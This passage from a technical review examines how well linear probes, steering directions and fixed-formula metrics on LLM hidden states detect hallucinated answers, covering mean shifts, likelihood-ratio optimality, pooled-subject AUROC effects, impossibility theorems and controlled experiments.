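*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from a model's hidden states, proves this. If two groups have the same average, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than one that always gives the same prediction, under any convex loss, including the one that logistic regression uses. The reverse is also true, so a linear classifier can do better than a constant if and only if the averages differ. Subtracting the component along δ makes the averages equal, which leaves a linear classifier almost nothing to separate the groups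 with.

In the two-number example, removing the direction (2, 2) leaves only the difference between the two numbers, h₁ − h₂, which averages −2 in both groups, so a linear classifier can no longer separate them. Yet the removed direction had an AUROC of only 0.75, and the second number alone would have reached 0.92. The classifier's failure after the removal therefore doesn't show that the removed direction was a good detector, or that it was the only one.

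It also doesn't show that the removal erased all the information. Suppose some value is always 0 for correct answers, while for hallucinated answers it is −3 half the time and 3 the other half. Both groups average 0, so a linear classifier fails, but a rule that flags any value far from 0 would separate them perfectly. Training a non-linear classifier after the removal could test whether the real hidden states contain something similar.

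Other results in the study are better evidence for a mean shift. The neural network did not beat the linear probe, which suggests that curved boundaries add little, at least while the difference is present. On TruthfulQA, the main directions of variation also had nearly the same strengths for correct and hallucinated answers, with correlations above 0.96. Those strengths should differ more if hallucinated answers were simply more scattered, as the ready-made formulas assume.

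### Is it a direction of truth?

A mean shift could still reflect something other than falsehood. Lee and colleagues ruled out length as the main explanation, since answer length alone had an AUROC of at most 0.61 and correcting for it changed the probe's AUROC by no more than 0.003. The signal was also widely spread, since a probe using just 100 randomly chosen values from the hidden state reached 0.840, slightly more than the plain difference in means across all of them. We would expect this if correct and hallucinated answers differed in many ways, possibly including style and word choice as well as truth.

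The directions also changed from one dataset to another. Lee and colleagues found that the absolute cosine similarity between them averaged about 0.12, which corresponds to an angle of about 83°. The directions were therefore nearly orthogonal, although they overlapped more than random directions in a space of this size, which would average about 0.013. A probe fitted to one dataset may therefore transfer poorly to another.

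Lee and colleagues suggest that each dataset contains a different type of hallucination. As evidence, they split TruthfulQA into two halves with different subjects and found that the halves' directions had a similarity of 0.85. But the answers in both halves were written in the same way, so the directions would also be similar if they mainly captured how the false answers were written. The test shows that the direction isn't specific to a subject, but it doesn't show whether the direction reflects a type of hallucination or the way the false answers were written.

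Marks and Tegmark found that the directions separating true from false can conflict even for simple statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated along opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", but in the 70-billion-parameter version they separated along the same direction. They suggest that smaller models may represent something like "closely associated" instead of "true". Paris and France are closely associated, so this feature would mark "Paris is in France" correctly but "Paris is not in France" incorrectly.

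The most serious limitation is that a direction learned from supplied answers may not work on answers the model generates itself. Lee and colleagues ran a small test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 TruthfulQA questions, and the model hallucinated on 370 of them. A probe on supplied answers reached an AUROC of 0.943. When they took the difference between the averages for true and false supplied answers and applied it to the model's own answers, the AUROC was 0.477, slightly below chance. The directions for supplied and generated answers were almost orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.095. The test covered only one model and one dataset, but it directly tested the assumption behind teacher forcing, that supplied answers can stand in for generated ones, and found that it did not hold.

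### An observer model

*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate "observer" model to check text it didn't write. The observer reads a source text followed by a sentence that may or may not agree with it, and a linear probe scores the observer's hidden state at the final full stop. Because the probe doesn't need the hidden states of the model that wrote the text, someone could use an open model to check text from a closed one.

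O'Neill and colleagues used news articles from two collections, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. They had a GPT-4.1 model replace a sentence in each summary with either one that the article supported or one containing an invented detail. They also created ContraTales, a set of 2,000 short stories with logical contradictions. One story opens with Jack, who has been bald for ten years, and ends with him going to the barber for a haircut.

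With Gemma-2-9B as the observer, the probe's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.99 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.97 on XSum, but 0.75 on ContraTales. With the larger Gemma-2-27B as the observer, it was 0.84 on ContraTales. If half the ContraTales stories have contradictory endings, a detector that flags every story gets an F1 of 0.67, so 0.75 is a modest result.

The probe also lost little accuracy when O'Neill and colleagues trained it on one news collection and tested it on the other. They base their claim of a transferable direction on this result, which seems to contradict Lee and colleagues' finding of nearly orthogonal directions. But both collections contain news, and a GPT-4.1 model wrote the false sentences for both from the same instructions, so the probe may have learned to recognise that model's inventions. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge this possibility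 but argue that the ContraTales results are harder to explain this way, though another model wrote the ContraTales endings too.

They also ran the probe on a million passages from the Pile, a large collection of general text. The highest-scoring passages had no obvious pattern, while the lowest-scoring ones were full of repetition. The lowest-scoring passage of all contained a forum question about healing spells twice, word for word. A repeated sentence is consistent with the text before it, but not necessarily true. The direction may partly measure how much new material a sentence introduces.

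### Does pushing along the direction change the answer?

To work as a detector, a direction only has to correlate reliably with truth. But a direction that the model uses when generating text is less likely to be a quirk of one dataset, so researchers also test the effect of steering, which adds a multiple of the direction to a hidden state during generation. The later layers then compute from the altered state.

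O'Neill and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B as it summarised news articles, and GPT-4.1 judged 128 summaries at each steering strength. When they steered the model strongly towards hallucination, 86% of the summaries contained unsupported claims and fewer than 5% were repetitive. When they steered it equally strongly the other way, 35% contained unsupported claims and 84% were repetitive.

Adding the direction changed what the model wrote, which is evidence of a causal effect but weak evidence that the direction controls truthfulness. A summary that keeps repeating itself makes fewer new claims, so it has fewer chances to get one wrong. The lowest-scoring passages in the Pile support the same explanation. Strongly adding a random direction would be a useful control, since that might also disrupt the text and cause repetition.

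Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, got a very different result on trivia questions. They trained probes on the models' own answers to 500 questions, then tried six strengths of steering on each of seven models. Not one wrong answer became correct. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | News summaries | Trivia questions |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma-2-2B | Seven models, 117 million to 7 billion parameters |
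| Training examples | Sentences by a GPT-4.1 model | Each model's own answers |
| Direction | Logistic regression weights | Difference between the averages |
| Place of the push | One layer, at the start of generation | One layer, at the start of generation |
| Success | No unsupported claims | An exact match with the correct answer |

How success is measured probably matters most. A model can avoid unsupported claims in a summary by copying the article or writing less. Correcting a trivia answer requires a particular fact, and steering can't supply one the model never learned. Switching from a wrong answer to "I don't know" would still have counted as a failure there.

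The directions on the trivia questions were also poor detectors. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.73, and in the five largest models the probability of the answer did better. Roy and colleagues suggest the failure may have occurred because the direction accompanies hallucination without causing it, or because a single push at one layer is the wrong intervention. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

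The exact zero is surprising because it held even when the models chose words partly at random, which should occasionally turn a wrong answer into a right one. The largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, got about 180 of the 500 questions wrong, so there were many chances for this to happen. The steering or the scoring may have had a technical problem, so the zero is weaker evidence than it appears.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) avoids the problem of missing knowledge by using medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from correct attempts with up to 81.5% accuracy. But 29 versions of steering, tested on 1,273 questions, barely changed the model's overall accuracy. The same code did change how often the model refused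 requests, so it could steer the model.

Liu then erased the direction instead of pushing along it. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points, while erasing random directions made almost no difference. This suggests that the model does use information along the direction, but that the information is mixed up with the general processing it uses to answer the question. A direction can therefore help cause an answer even if pushing along it doesn't improve the answer.

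Changing a model's hidden states has had small causal effects when the model only had to choose between given options. Marks and Tegmark made LLaMA-2 models judge false statements to be true and true ones to be false. Directions calculated as differences between averages influenced these judgements more than directions from other kinds of probe. Lee and colleagues tried something similar with Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Accuracy differed by about 6 percentage points between the strongest pushes in opposite directions, which was more than random directions could explain. But they describe a positive push as moving away from hallucination, while their formula moves towards it, so it isn't clear which push helped.

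*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a detecting direction can be from a useful steering direction. Gemma 2-2B was asked about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe and the difference between the average hidden states for the two kinds of question both separated them with an AUROC of 1.0, but steering along that difference made the model invent more answers. Steering along another detecting direction, built from the weights that turn hidden states into words, reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%. The two detecting directions were about 83° apart, so detecting invented things didn't identify a unique direction for steering.

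The second detecting direction was also about 83° from a direction that promotes refusals. When Galeone and colleagues rotated it 15° towards refusal and steered the model along the rotated direction, the model declined 73% of questions about obviously invented things, up from 40%. For more plausible inventions, such as a non-existent treaty, the figure rose from 13% to 60%. The model wrongly declined only one of 55 questions about real things. The steering produced refusals rather than corrected facts, and the probe detected unfamiliar subjects in the questions before the model had answered.

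## Could one number be enough in principle?

In principle, yes. For any internal state that a detector can read, there is one number that ranks answers at least as well as any other use of that state. It is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (how common the state is among hallucinated answers) / (how common it is among correct answers)

The internal state can include every hidden state and attention weight. Reducing these millions of values to this one number discards much of the information about grammar and topic, but nothing that would help separate hallucinated answers from correct ones. However, nobody knows how to calculate this number for a real model.

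### Why the likelihood ratio can't be beaten

Suppose that a model's internal states fell into just four patterns:

| Pattern | Share of hallucinated answers | Share of correct answers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| B | 30% | 15% | 2 |
| C | 20% | 40% | 0.5 |
| D | 10% | 40% | 0.25 |

If a user will accept false alarms on 5% of correct answers, flagging every answer with pattern A reaches that limit and catches 40% of the hallucinations. Flagging a third of the answers with pattern B produces just as many false alarms but catches only 10%, and patterns C and D give even less. Whatever the limit, the best policy is to flag answers with the highest-ratio pattern first and work down.

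In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved the general result that a test based on the likelihood ratio misses the fewest cases at any fixed false-alarm rate (*Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations*, 2026). Ranking cases by this ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC, as Sewak, Siegfried and Hothorn (2026) explain in *Transformation Discriminant Analysis for Constructing Optimal Biomarker Combinations*, a paper on combining medical measurements into one diagnostic score. The best AUROC in the table is 0.79, and a neural network that read the same four patterns could not exceed it.

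Ranking answers by the probability that they are hallucinated, given their internal state, produces the same order. If the base rate (the share of answers that are hallucinated) is 20%, the odds of hallucination are 1 to 4 before we look at the state. Pattern A multiplies those odds by 8, which makes them 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%. At a base rate of 5%, the probability would be 30%, but pattern A would still rank first.

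The guarantee covers only detectors that read the same state, so a detector that also consults an encyclopedia could do better. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) relies on a related rule, the data-processing inequality. Under this rule, nothing calculated from a hidden state can carry more information about a quantity than the hidden state does.

### Nobody knows the right function

To calculate the likelihood ratio, we need the full distribution of internal states for both kinds of answer. Sewak and colleagues say such distributions are challenging to estimate even in medical testing, which involves far fewer measurements than the 4,096 numbers in a typical hidden state.

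Assumptions about the distributions make the problem easier. If both groups follow bell curves with the same covariance, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a weighted sum, with the weights that linear discriminant analysis uses. The best possible AUROC is then

AUROC = Φ(√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ / 2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In the earlier two-number example, δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is 4/16 + 4/1 = 4.25, which gives the same 0.93 that the tilted direction reached. That direction was therefore the best possible detector, linear or not.

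If the covariances differ, the log-likelihood ratio also contains squares and products of the values, which a weighted sum can't reproduce. The earlier example of a value that is 0 for correct answers and −3 or 3 for hallucinated ones is an extreme case, because only the value's square separates the groups.

A ready-made formula is a guess at the right function. Raimondi and colleagues, for example, hypothesize that the probability of the kind of hallucination they target never falls as the D-Score rises. If that is true, setting a threshold is the best way to use the D-Score, but there could still be much better ways to use the hidden states.

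*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured how much performance is lost by using the wrong function in the related task of raising an alarm soon after a hallucination begins. The detectors used 33 output-side signals per token, including token probabilities, from answers in RAGTruth. In theory, the fastest method keeps a running total of the tokens' log-likelihood ratios and resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative. Allowing one false alarm per 100 correct tokens on average, Itkin estimated that the shortest possible average delay is about 1.3 tokens. This is ln 100 divided by 3.5, the average evidence in nats from each hallucinated token.

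The real detectors were much slower. A formula that treated the 33 signals as independent bell curves took 41 tokens, and a linear classifier took 31. A non-linear classifier that also judged each token separately took 18. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens, took 11 to 13. These figures understate the delay because they count only the hallucinations that the network caught. Every detector missed more than two thirds of all the hallucinations.

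Most of the improvement over the linear classifier therefore came from a better function of the same signals. Itkin calculates that the network's score still used only about 22% of the available information. But the minimum delay is a rough estimate, and the 22% probably is too, because the 3.5 nats comes from the same bell-curve assumption that Itkin blames for the formula's slow alarms.

A formula can even rate wrong answers as safer than correct ones. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, tested CoE-C, a fixed-formula metric, on questions about obscure subjects. Its AUROC was 0.75 with Qwen-3-4B but 0.18 with Gemma-2-9B, which means it usually rated Gemma's correct answers as riskier than its wrong ones. They then trained a small network on labelled answers to convert the score into a probability of being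 correct, which raised the AUROC to 0.82. Reversing the score would have worked about as well. The score did contain information about Gemma's errors, but it took labelled answers to find out whether a high score meant a correct answer or a wrong one.

### Errors that leave no trace

If hallucinated and correct answers produce exactly the same distribution of internal states, the likelihood ratio is 1 everywhere, so every internal metric has an AUROC of 0.5, whatever its formula.

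Srey and colleagues prove a more general limit for scores that carry only a little information:

|AUROC − 0.5| ≤ √(I / (2p(1 − p)))

Here p is the share of answers that are correct, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much the score reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is correct. When half the answers are correct, a score that perfectly separated correct answers from incorrect ones would have 0.69 nats of mutual information. A score with 0.01 nats can't have an AUROC above 0.64.

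They also show that the entropy of token probabilities can carry almost no such information. In their construction, a model chooses between a correct and an incorrect answer that differ at one important point and are otherwise routine, so the two have nearly identical entropy. This proves that entropy can fail almost completely, but not that it often does in real models.

Raimondi and colleagues use an imaginary "ideal calibrated probe" to distinguish errors that leave a trace inside the model from those that don't. The probe has access to all the information inside the model and gives each claim a probability of being supported. It is calibrated, so, for example, 90% of the claims it gives a probability of 0.9 are supported. They call a text an internal hallucination if it contains an unsupported claim to which the probe gives a probability of at most β, a tolerance below 0.5 (Definition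 2).

Suppose β is 0.2 and a model makes two false claims, which the probe rates at 0.1 and 0.9. Only the first counts as an internal hallucination, because its rating is below β. Among 1,000 claims rated at 0.9, about 100 are unsupported. The probe has already used all the information inside the model, so distinguishing those 100 from the other 900 would require outside evidence.

Nobody can build this probe, so Raimondi and colleagues approximated it by asking each model whether the texts in FAVA-Annotation contained hallucinations. They then removed the hallucinated texts that the model failed to flag. The D-Score's AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73 with Llama-3-8B, but only from 0.64 to 0.65 with Vicuna-7B, and it stayed at 0.63 with Llama-2-7B. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that much of the D-Score's error comes from hallucinations that the model can't recognise, but only the Llama-3-8B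 result gives this conclusion much support. The sample for that model is also unclear, because the paper lists 118 texts although all 167 accurate ones should have remained.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. It separates hallucinations based on a strong learned association, such as naming Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, from those with no such basis. With LLaMA-3-8B, trained probes detected the unassociated errors with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93, but the associated ones with only 0.58 to 0.69. The lower scores don't prove that the model's internal states contain no trace of the associated errors, since another function of the same states might find one.

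### What happens when subjects are mixed

Mixing subjects can lower the AUROC much further than in the earlier six-answer example. Suppose a metric's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.5. In history, correct answers average 0 and hallucinated ones average 1. In chemistry, both averages are 3 points higher.

Within either subject, a random hallucinated answer scores 1 point more than a random correct one on average. The standard deviation of this gap is 0.5 × √2, or 0.71, so the AUROC is Φ(1/0.71) = 0.92. If we combine the subjects in equal numbers, with the same base rate in each, four kinds of pair are equally likely:

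| Hallucinated answer | Correct answer | Average gap | Chance that the hallucinated answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | History | 1 | 0.92 |
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 1 | 0.92 |
| Chemistry | History | 4 | 1.00 |
| History | Chemistry | −2 | 0.002 |

The average is 0.71. Adding a third subject with a baseline of 6 lowers the AUROC to 0.64, and with ten subjects spaced the same way it would be 0.54. As the number of subjects grows, more of the pairs compare answers from different subjects, and the baselines determine almost all those comparisons. This may be why Yeats and colleagues' attention formula did worse on three pooled tasks than on any of them separately.

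One number could still be enough here, because subtracting each subject's baseline from the score restores the AUROC to 0.92 and still gives a single score. The likelihood ratio for the full internal state would automatically include this correction, provided that the state encodes the subject. The original score alone isn't always enough. If the baselines were only 1 point apart, a hallucinated history answer and a correct chemistry answer would both average 1. The AUROC would be 0.84, and no recalculation using only the original score could raise it.

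Medical statisticians have the same problem with tests whose baseline varies between hospitals. *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2009) recommends a separate threshold for each group, set so that every group has the same false-alarm rate. In the example, thresholds of 0.5 for history and 3.5 for chemistry would each catch 84% of hallucinations and wrongly flag 16% of correct answers. *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) takes this approach with a formula based on attention, and reports 88.75% accuracy on 80 texts. Anyone using such a detector has to know each text's subject and have labelled examples from that subject.

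Janes and colleagues also show that mixing groups can make a test look better than it is when the group with the higher baseline also has a higher proportion of cases. If 20% of the history answers and 80% of the chemistry answers were hallucinated, the combined AUROC would be 0.93, slightly above the 0.92 within each subject. A score that identified only the subject would still reach 0.80, even though it could not detect hallucinations within either subject.

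### Formal impossibility results

Several papers argue that some hallucination is mathematically unavoidable. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews two such arguments. One compares a model's checking of its own output to the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. The other shows that no language model can learn every computable function. Both are about eliminating all errors, so they don't rule out a metric that catches most of them.

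Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study detection directly in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. They imagine a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements that are true in it. A detector is given the list but not told which world is real. It receives the real world's true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the model produces any given statement. It must decide whether the model ever produces a false one, and it succeeds if its verdict eventually becomes correct and stays correct. The setup has no prompts, no mistakes in the data and no limits on computing power.

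"(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models" proves that detection is possible exactly when a learner could eventually identify the real world from the true statements given to the detector. Work on language learning by Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had already shown that this is impossible for most collections of possible worlds.

A small example shows why. The statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world n, only statements 1 to n are true, and in one further world they all are. The model produces every statement, so it hallucinates in every world except the one where all of them are true. The detector receives only true statements, beginning with statement 1 over and over. It must eventually flag the model as hallucinating, because this might be world 1. Statement 2 then repeats until the detector flags the model again, followed by statement 3, and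 so on forever. Every statement eventually appears, so all of them are true and the model never hallucinates, yet the detector keeps flagging it.

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a different collection, in which each world consists of the multiples of one whole number. That example is mistaken, because the smallest number in each world identifies that world and must eventually appear. The error doesn't affect their theorem.

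Labelled errors reverse the result. If the detector eventually sees every possible statement, correctly labelled as true or false, it can succeed with any countable list of worlds, because it only has to check whether the model produces any statement labelled false. This is closer to looking up answers than to learning a general rule. The theorem gives no limit on how many labels the detector needs. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many it needs and what happens when some labels are wrong.

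The theorem supports training detectors on labelled errors as well as correct answers, as is done with linear probes. The likelihood ratio also supports this, because its numerator describes hallucinated answers. A detector trained only on correct answers can flag an unusual internal state, but it can't distinguish a state that is more common among errors from one that is just rare.

The theorem doesn't prove that a fixed formula must fail. Its detector never reads hidden states, and a formula's designer adds an assumption about how errors affect those states. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a probe trained on a few thousand labelled answers will work on new ones. Finally, it concerns whether a model ever hallucinates, while an internal metric has to rank individual answers.

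## What do small controlled experiments show the metrics respond to?

A controlled experiment changes one property of an answer and keeps the rest the same, so any change in a metric's score must come from that property. One clear counterexample is also enough to refute a general claim, such as that hallucinated text produces more scattered hidden states. These experiments are less useful for predicting how a metric will perform in ordinary use, because their answers are simple and their samples are usually small.

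### Five flaws in one template

Yeats and colleagues, most of them at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, built their experiment from 550 questions with numerical answers. Of these, 400 ask for the product of two numbers between 40 and 59, 70 ask for the year of a historical event, and 80 ask how many times a word appears in a list. Every response quotes the question before answering it, as in "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." They then introduced five flaws separately, each at three levels of severity. These are the most severe versions:

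| Flaw | What changes |
|---|---|
| Incorrectness | The answer is off by 100 to 999 in multiplication, 21 to 50 years in history, or 3 in counting |
| Under-confidence | The word "not" comes before the correct answer |
| Irrelevance | The prompt asks a question from a different subject |
| Incoherence | The response appears four times, with a wrong answer each time except the last |
| Incompleteness | The response stops after 70% of its length |

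Not all of these responses are hallucinations. An off-topic response can be true, and one that stops before the answer may contain no claim. The label "under-confidence" fits the milder versions, which use "probably" and "maybe", but not the version that puts "not" before a correct answer, because that makes the statement false.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read all the responses through teacher forcing, and Yeats and colleagues calculated three fixed-formula metrics at each of its 32 layers. For the pooled test they used 75 multiplication questions and all the history and counting questions, so that the subjects had roughly equal weight. The table gives the AUROC for separating responses with the most severe flaws from correct ones, using the best layer in each case:

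| Flaw | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Under-confidence | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Irrelevance | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Incoherence | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Incompleteness | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

Pooled across subjects, all three metrics were close to chance on incorrectness, the flaw that matters most for detecting hallucinations, but results varied widely between subjects. For the largest errors, the hidden score reached 0.92 in multiplication, 0.69 in history and 0.53 in counting. In multiplication it still reached 0.88 when the answer was off by less than 10, an error of under 1% in a product of about 2,500. This model's hidden states therefore respond to a wrong product, even when it is plausible.

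The counting questions may be harder because each one contains between 3 and 12 copies of the same word, and the response repeats them all. Yeats and colleagues found that the hidden score varied much more among counting questions than among multiplication questions. Changing one number at the end has little effect compared with that variation.

The best layer also depended on the subject, so a layer chosen using multiplication questions would have been a poor choice for history. For multiplication, the best layer was 30 or 31, close to the model's output. For history and counting, it was usually between 14 and 16.

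### Repetition and length

An AUROC of 0.03 means that in 97% of pairs the correct response had a higher hidden score than the self-contradictory one, so the metric separates the two groups almost perfectly but in the wrong direction. Since 0.03 comes from the best of the 32 layers, the direction was wrong at every layer. A user who flagged high scores would miss nearly all the self-contradictory responses. Flagging low scores instead would catch them but miss the off-topic ones.

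Repetition could explain both results. Repeated text tends to produce similar hidden states, which enclose a smaller volume and so lower the score. A correct response quotes its own prompt, so the same question appears twice. An off-topic pair contains two different questions, and its hidden states point in more varied directions. In an incoherent response, the question appears five times, once in the prompt and four times in the response. The hidden score detected irrelevance best in the first layer, where the hidden states still mostly reflect the words themselves. We would expect this if the metric were responding to repeated words rather than to an internal signal that the reply was off topic.

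The experiment can't show whether contradiction causes the hidden score to fall, because it doesn't include a response that repeats the correct answer four times. If the score fell just as far for that response, contradiction would not be the cause. The under-confidence test also lacks a control. Inserting a harmless word such as "exactly" would have shown whether the metrics respond to the meaning of "not" or just to an extra word in a fixed template.

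Response length could also explain these results, because incoherent responses are about four times as long as correct ones and incomplete responses are shorter. On the multiplication questions, matrix entropy had an AUROC of 0.99 for incoherence and 0.00 for incompleteness, which is almost exactly what counting tokens would give. The hidden score and attention score had the opposite pattern, with 0.00 for incoherence and 0.99 for incompleteness. Raimondi and colleagues suggest calculating the D-Score over short spans of a response, which would reduce this problem and could also show where an error is.

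### Comparing an answer with altered copies

Yeats and colleagues correct for the different baselines of different subjects with perturbation normalisation, which compares each response with copies of itself that differ only in the answer. They add −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the answer, which gives six altered copies, and calculate the metric for each one. The normalised score is

normalised score = (original score − average of the altered scores) / standard deviation of the altered scores

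Suppose a response gives 4 × 3 as 12 and has a hidden score of 2.40. Altered copies with the answers 7, 10, 11, 13, 14 and 17 score 2.50, 2.48, 2.46, 2.46, 2.48 and 2.50. Their average is 2.48 and their standard deviation is about 0.016, so the normalised score is −4.9, which means the correct answer's score is unusually low compared with those of the altered copies.

Now suppose the response contains 13, which scores 2.46. Its altered copies contain 8, 11, 12, 14, 15 and 18 instead. If 8, 15 and 18 each score 2.50, the average is 2.47 and the standard deviation is 0.036, so the normalised score is −0.4. The wrong answer scores about the same as its altered copies. If another subject raised every score by 3 points, neither normalised score would change.

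On the pooled questions, normalisation raised the hidden score's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96 for the smallest errors. Matrix entropy also reached 0.96, and the attention score rose from 0.55 to 0.89. The hidden states therefore contained information about the errors, but differences between questions had obscured it. Normalisation also improved detection within single subjects, because baselines differ even between questions on the same subject.

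The altered copies often included the correct answer. In counting, the smallest errors were all off by 1, so one of the copies was always correct. If the planted errors were evenly distributed, one of the copies was also correct for about 60% of the history errors and a third of the multiplication errors, which brings the total to about two thirds of the pooled set. This probably didn't create the effect, because Yeats and colleagues also found good separation for larger errors, whose altered copies mostly didn't include the correct answer.

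The method requires locating the answer in the response and replacing it with suitable alternatives, and a template makes both easy. Yeats and colleagues suggest using another language model to locate the answer. Adding 1 or 5 produces suitable alternatives for a year or a product, but there is no obvious equivalent for an explanation of why a treaty failed. A response with 20 checkable claims would need 20 sets of alternatives, and with six copies per claim, the model would have to process 120 extra texts.

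Ranking the same altered answers by the probability the model assigns to each one might work as well, and it would be simpler because it doesn't use hidden states. Yeats and colleagues don't test this, so their result doesn't show that the internal metric adds anything to token probabilities.

It is also unclear whether the method would work on a model's own mistakes. In the experiment, someone else chose the wrong number, and the model usually had a chance of knowing a better one. When a model writes a wrong answer itself, it has often given that answer a higher probability than nearby alternatives, so the wrong answer might be the one that looks normal.

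### Probes, EigenScore and attention entropy on the same answers

In June 2026, *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* compared several kinds of detector on the same material. It used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, quantized so that each weight takes fewer bits (here 4) and the model fits on an ordinary graphics card. Each combination of model and dataset had 400 supplied answers, half of them correct. The probes were trained on 70% of these, and the test set was another 20%, or about 80 answers.

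The datasets were TruthfulQA, HaluEval-QA (questions with a supporting passage), FEVER (claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes) and a synthetic set of simple facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the three models:

| Dataset | Linear probe | Attention entropy | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.904–0.915 | 0.489–0.603 | 0.433–0.525 |
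| HaluEval-QA | 0.997–0.998 | 0.866–0.941 | 0.439–0.529 |
| FEVER | 0.921–0.960 | 0.580–0.686 | 0.497–0.527 |
| Synthetic facts | 0.998–1.000 | 0.639–0.774 | 0.489–0.528 |

EigenScore had almost no chance of succeeding in this design because it compares ten newly generated answers and does not use the supplied one. When a correct and an incorrect answer share a prompt, any difference between their scores therefore comes from random sampling. The study also used the last layer, whereas Chen and colleagues used the middle one.

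Attention entropy is a fixed-formula metric that measures how widely the answer's last token spreads its attention. It worked well only on HaluEval-QA, where the model had a passage to consult. The study attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. But the best results came from the first layer, where attention weights depend only on the tokens and their positions because the model hasn't yet combined information from different words. The metric could instead be detecting words shared by the passage and the answer, or differences in how the correct and incorrect answers are written. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers in HaluEval tend to be longer, so the metric could also be responding to length.

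The probes' near-perfect scores on synthetic facts should also be read with some caution. The study describes 78 facts with one true and one false statement each, or 156 statements in total, so a set of 400 must contain duplicates or variants. The study split the data at random within each class, so the same facts probably appeared in both training and testing, and a probe could score well by memorizing them. The TruthfulQA results are more informative, and they are close to those of Lee and colleagues on the same dataset.

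Despite these problems, the comparison shows that a measure of spread can fail to reveal false answers. Attention entropy scored 0.941 on one dataset but 0.603 on another with the same Llama model, while a trained probe exceeded 0.9 on both.

### Unfamiliar wording and learned associations

Other experiments have varied how a statement is written or what a model has learned. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements by adding typos, negating them, rearranging their words or translating them into French and Spanish. They measured how well probes could separate true statements from false ones in ten models. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC on Azaria and Mitchell's statements was at least 0.96 before the changes and fell as the altered text became harder for the model to predict.

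Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version, so the fall means that true and false statements had become harder to separate in the hidden states themselves, not just that the probes were meeting unfamiliar text. The separation also weakened when they looked only at exam questions the model had answered correctly. Heavy typos and machine translation can damage a statement's meaning, which may account for part of the decline. Even so, a probe's score seems to depend on how familiar the wording is as well as on whether the statement is true.

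In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people and trained small models on biographies of half of them, to control what the models learned. Each person had six attributes, including a birth city, a university and an employer. They varied how strongly a surname predicted an attribute. At a strength of 0 the surname was uninformative, while at 0.9 it determined the attribute nine times in ten. When the link was strong, a model could make a confident guess about a person it hadn't been trained on from the surname alone.

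As this link became stronger, linear probes, the attention score and measures based on token probabilities all became worse at detecting errors. The result was similar when Wang and colleagues taught the invented biographies to SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model. Only the association had changed, not the questions or the way of asking them, so this is good evidence that these detectors respond partly to whether the model has some learned basis for its answer, even if that basis is wrong. Cheang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about real people and places by blocking the attention that carries information about the subject of a question. Correct answers and errors based on strong associations both depended heavily on that information, while other errors depended on it much less.

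### How far a small sample can mislead

An AUROC from a small test is only an estimate, and a different sample of answers would give a different figure. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* gives a standard formula for the likely size of the error:

standard error = √[ A²(1 − A) / ((1 + A)n₁) + A(1 − A)² / ((2 − A)n₀) ]

Here A is the AUROC, n₁ is the number of hallucinated answers and n₀ is the number of correct ones. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true AUROC.

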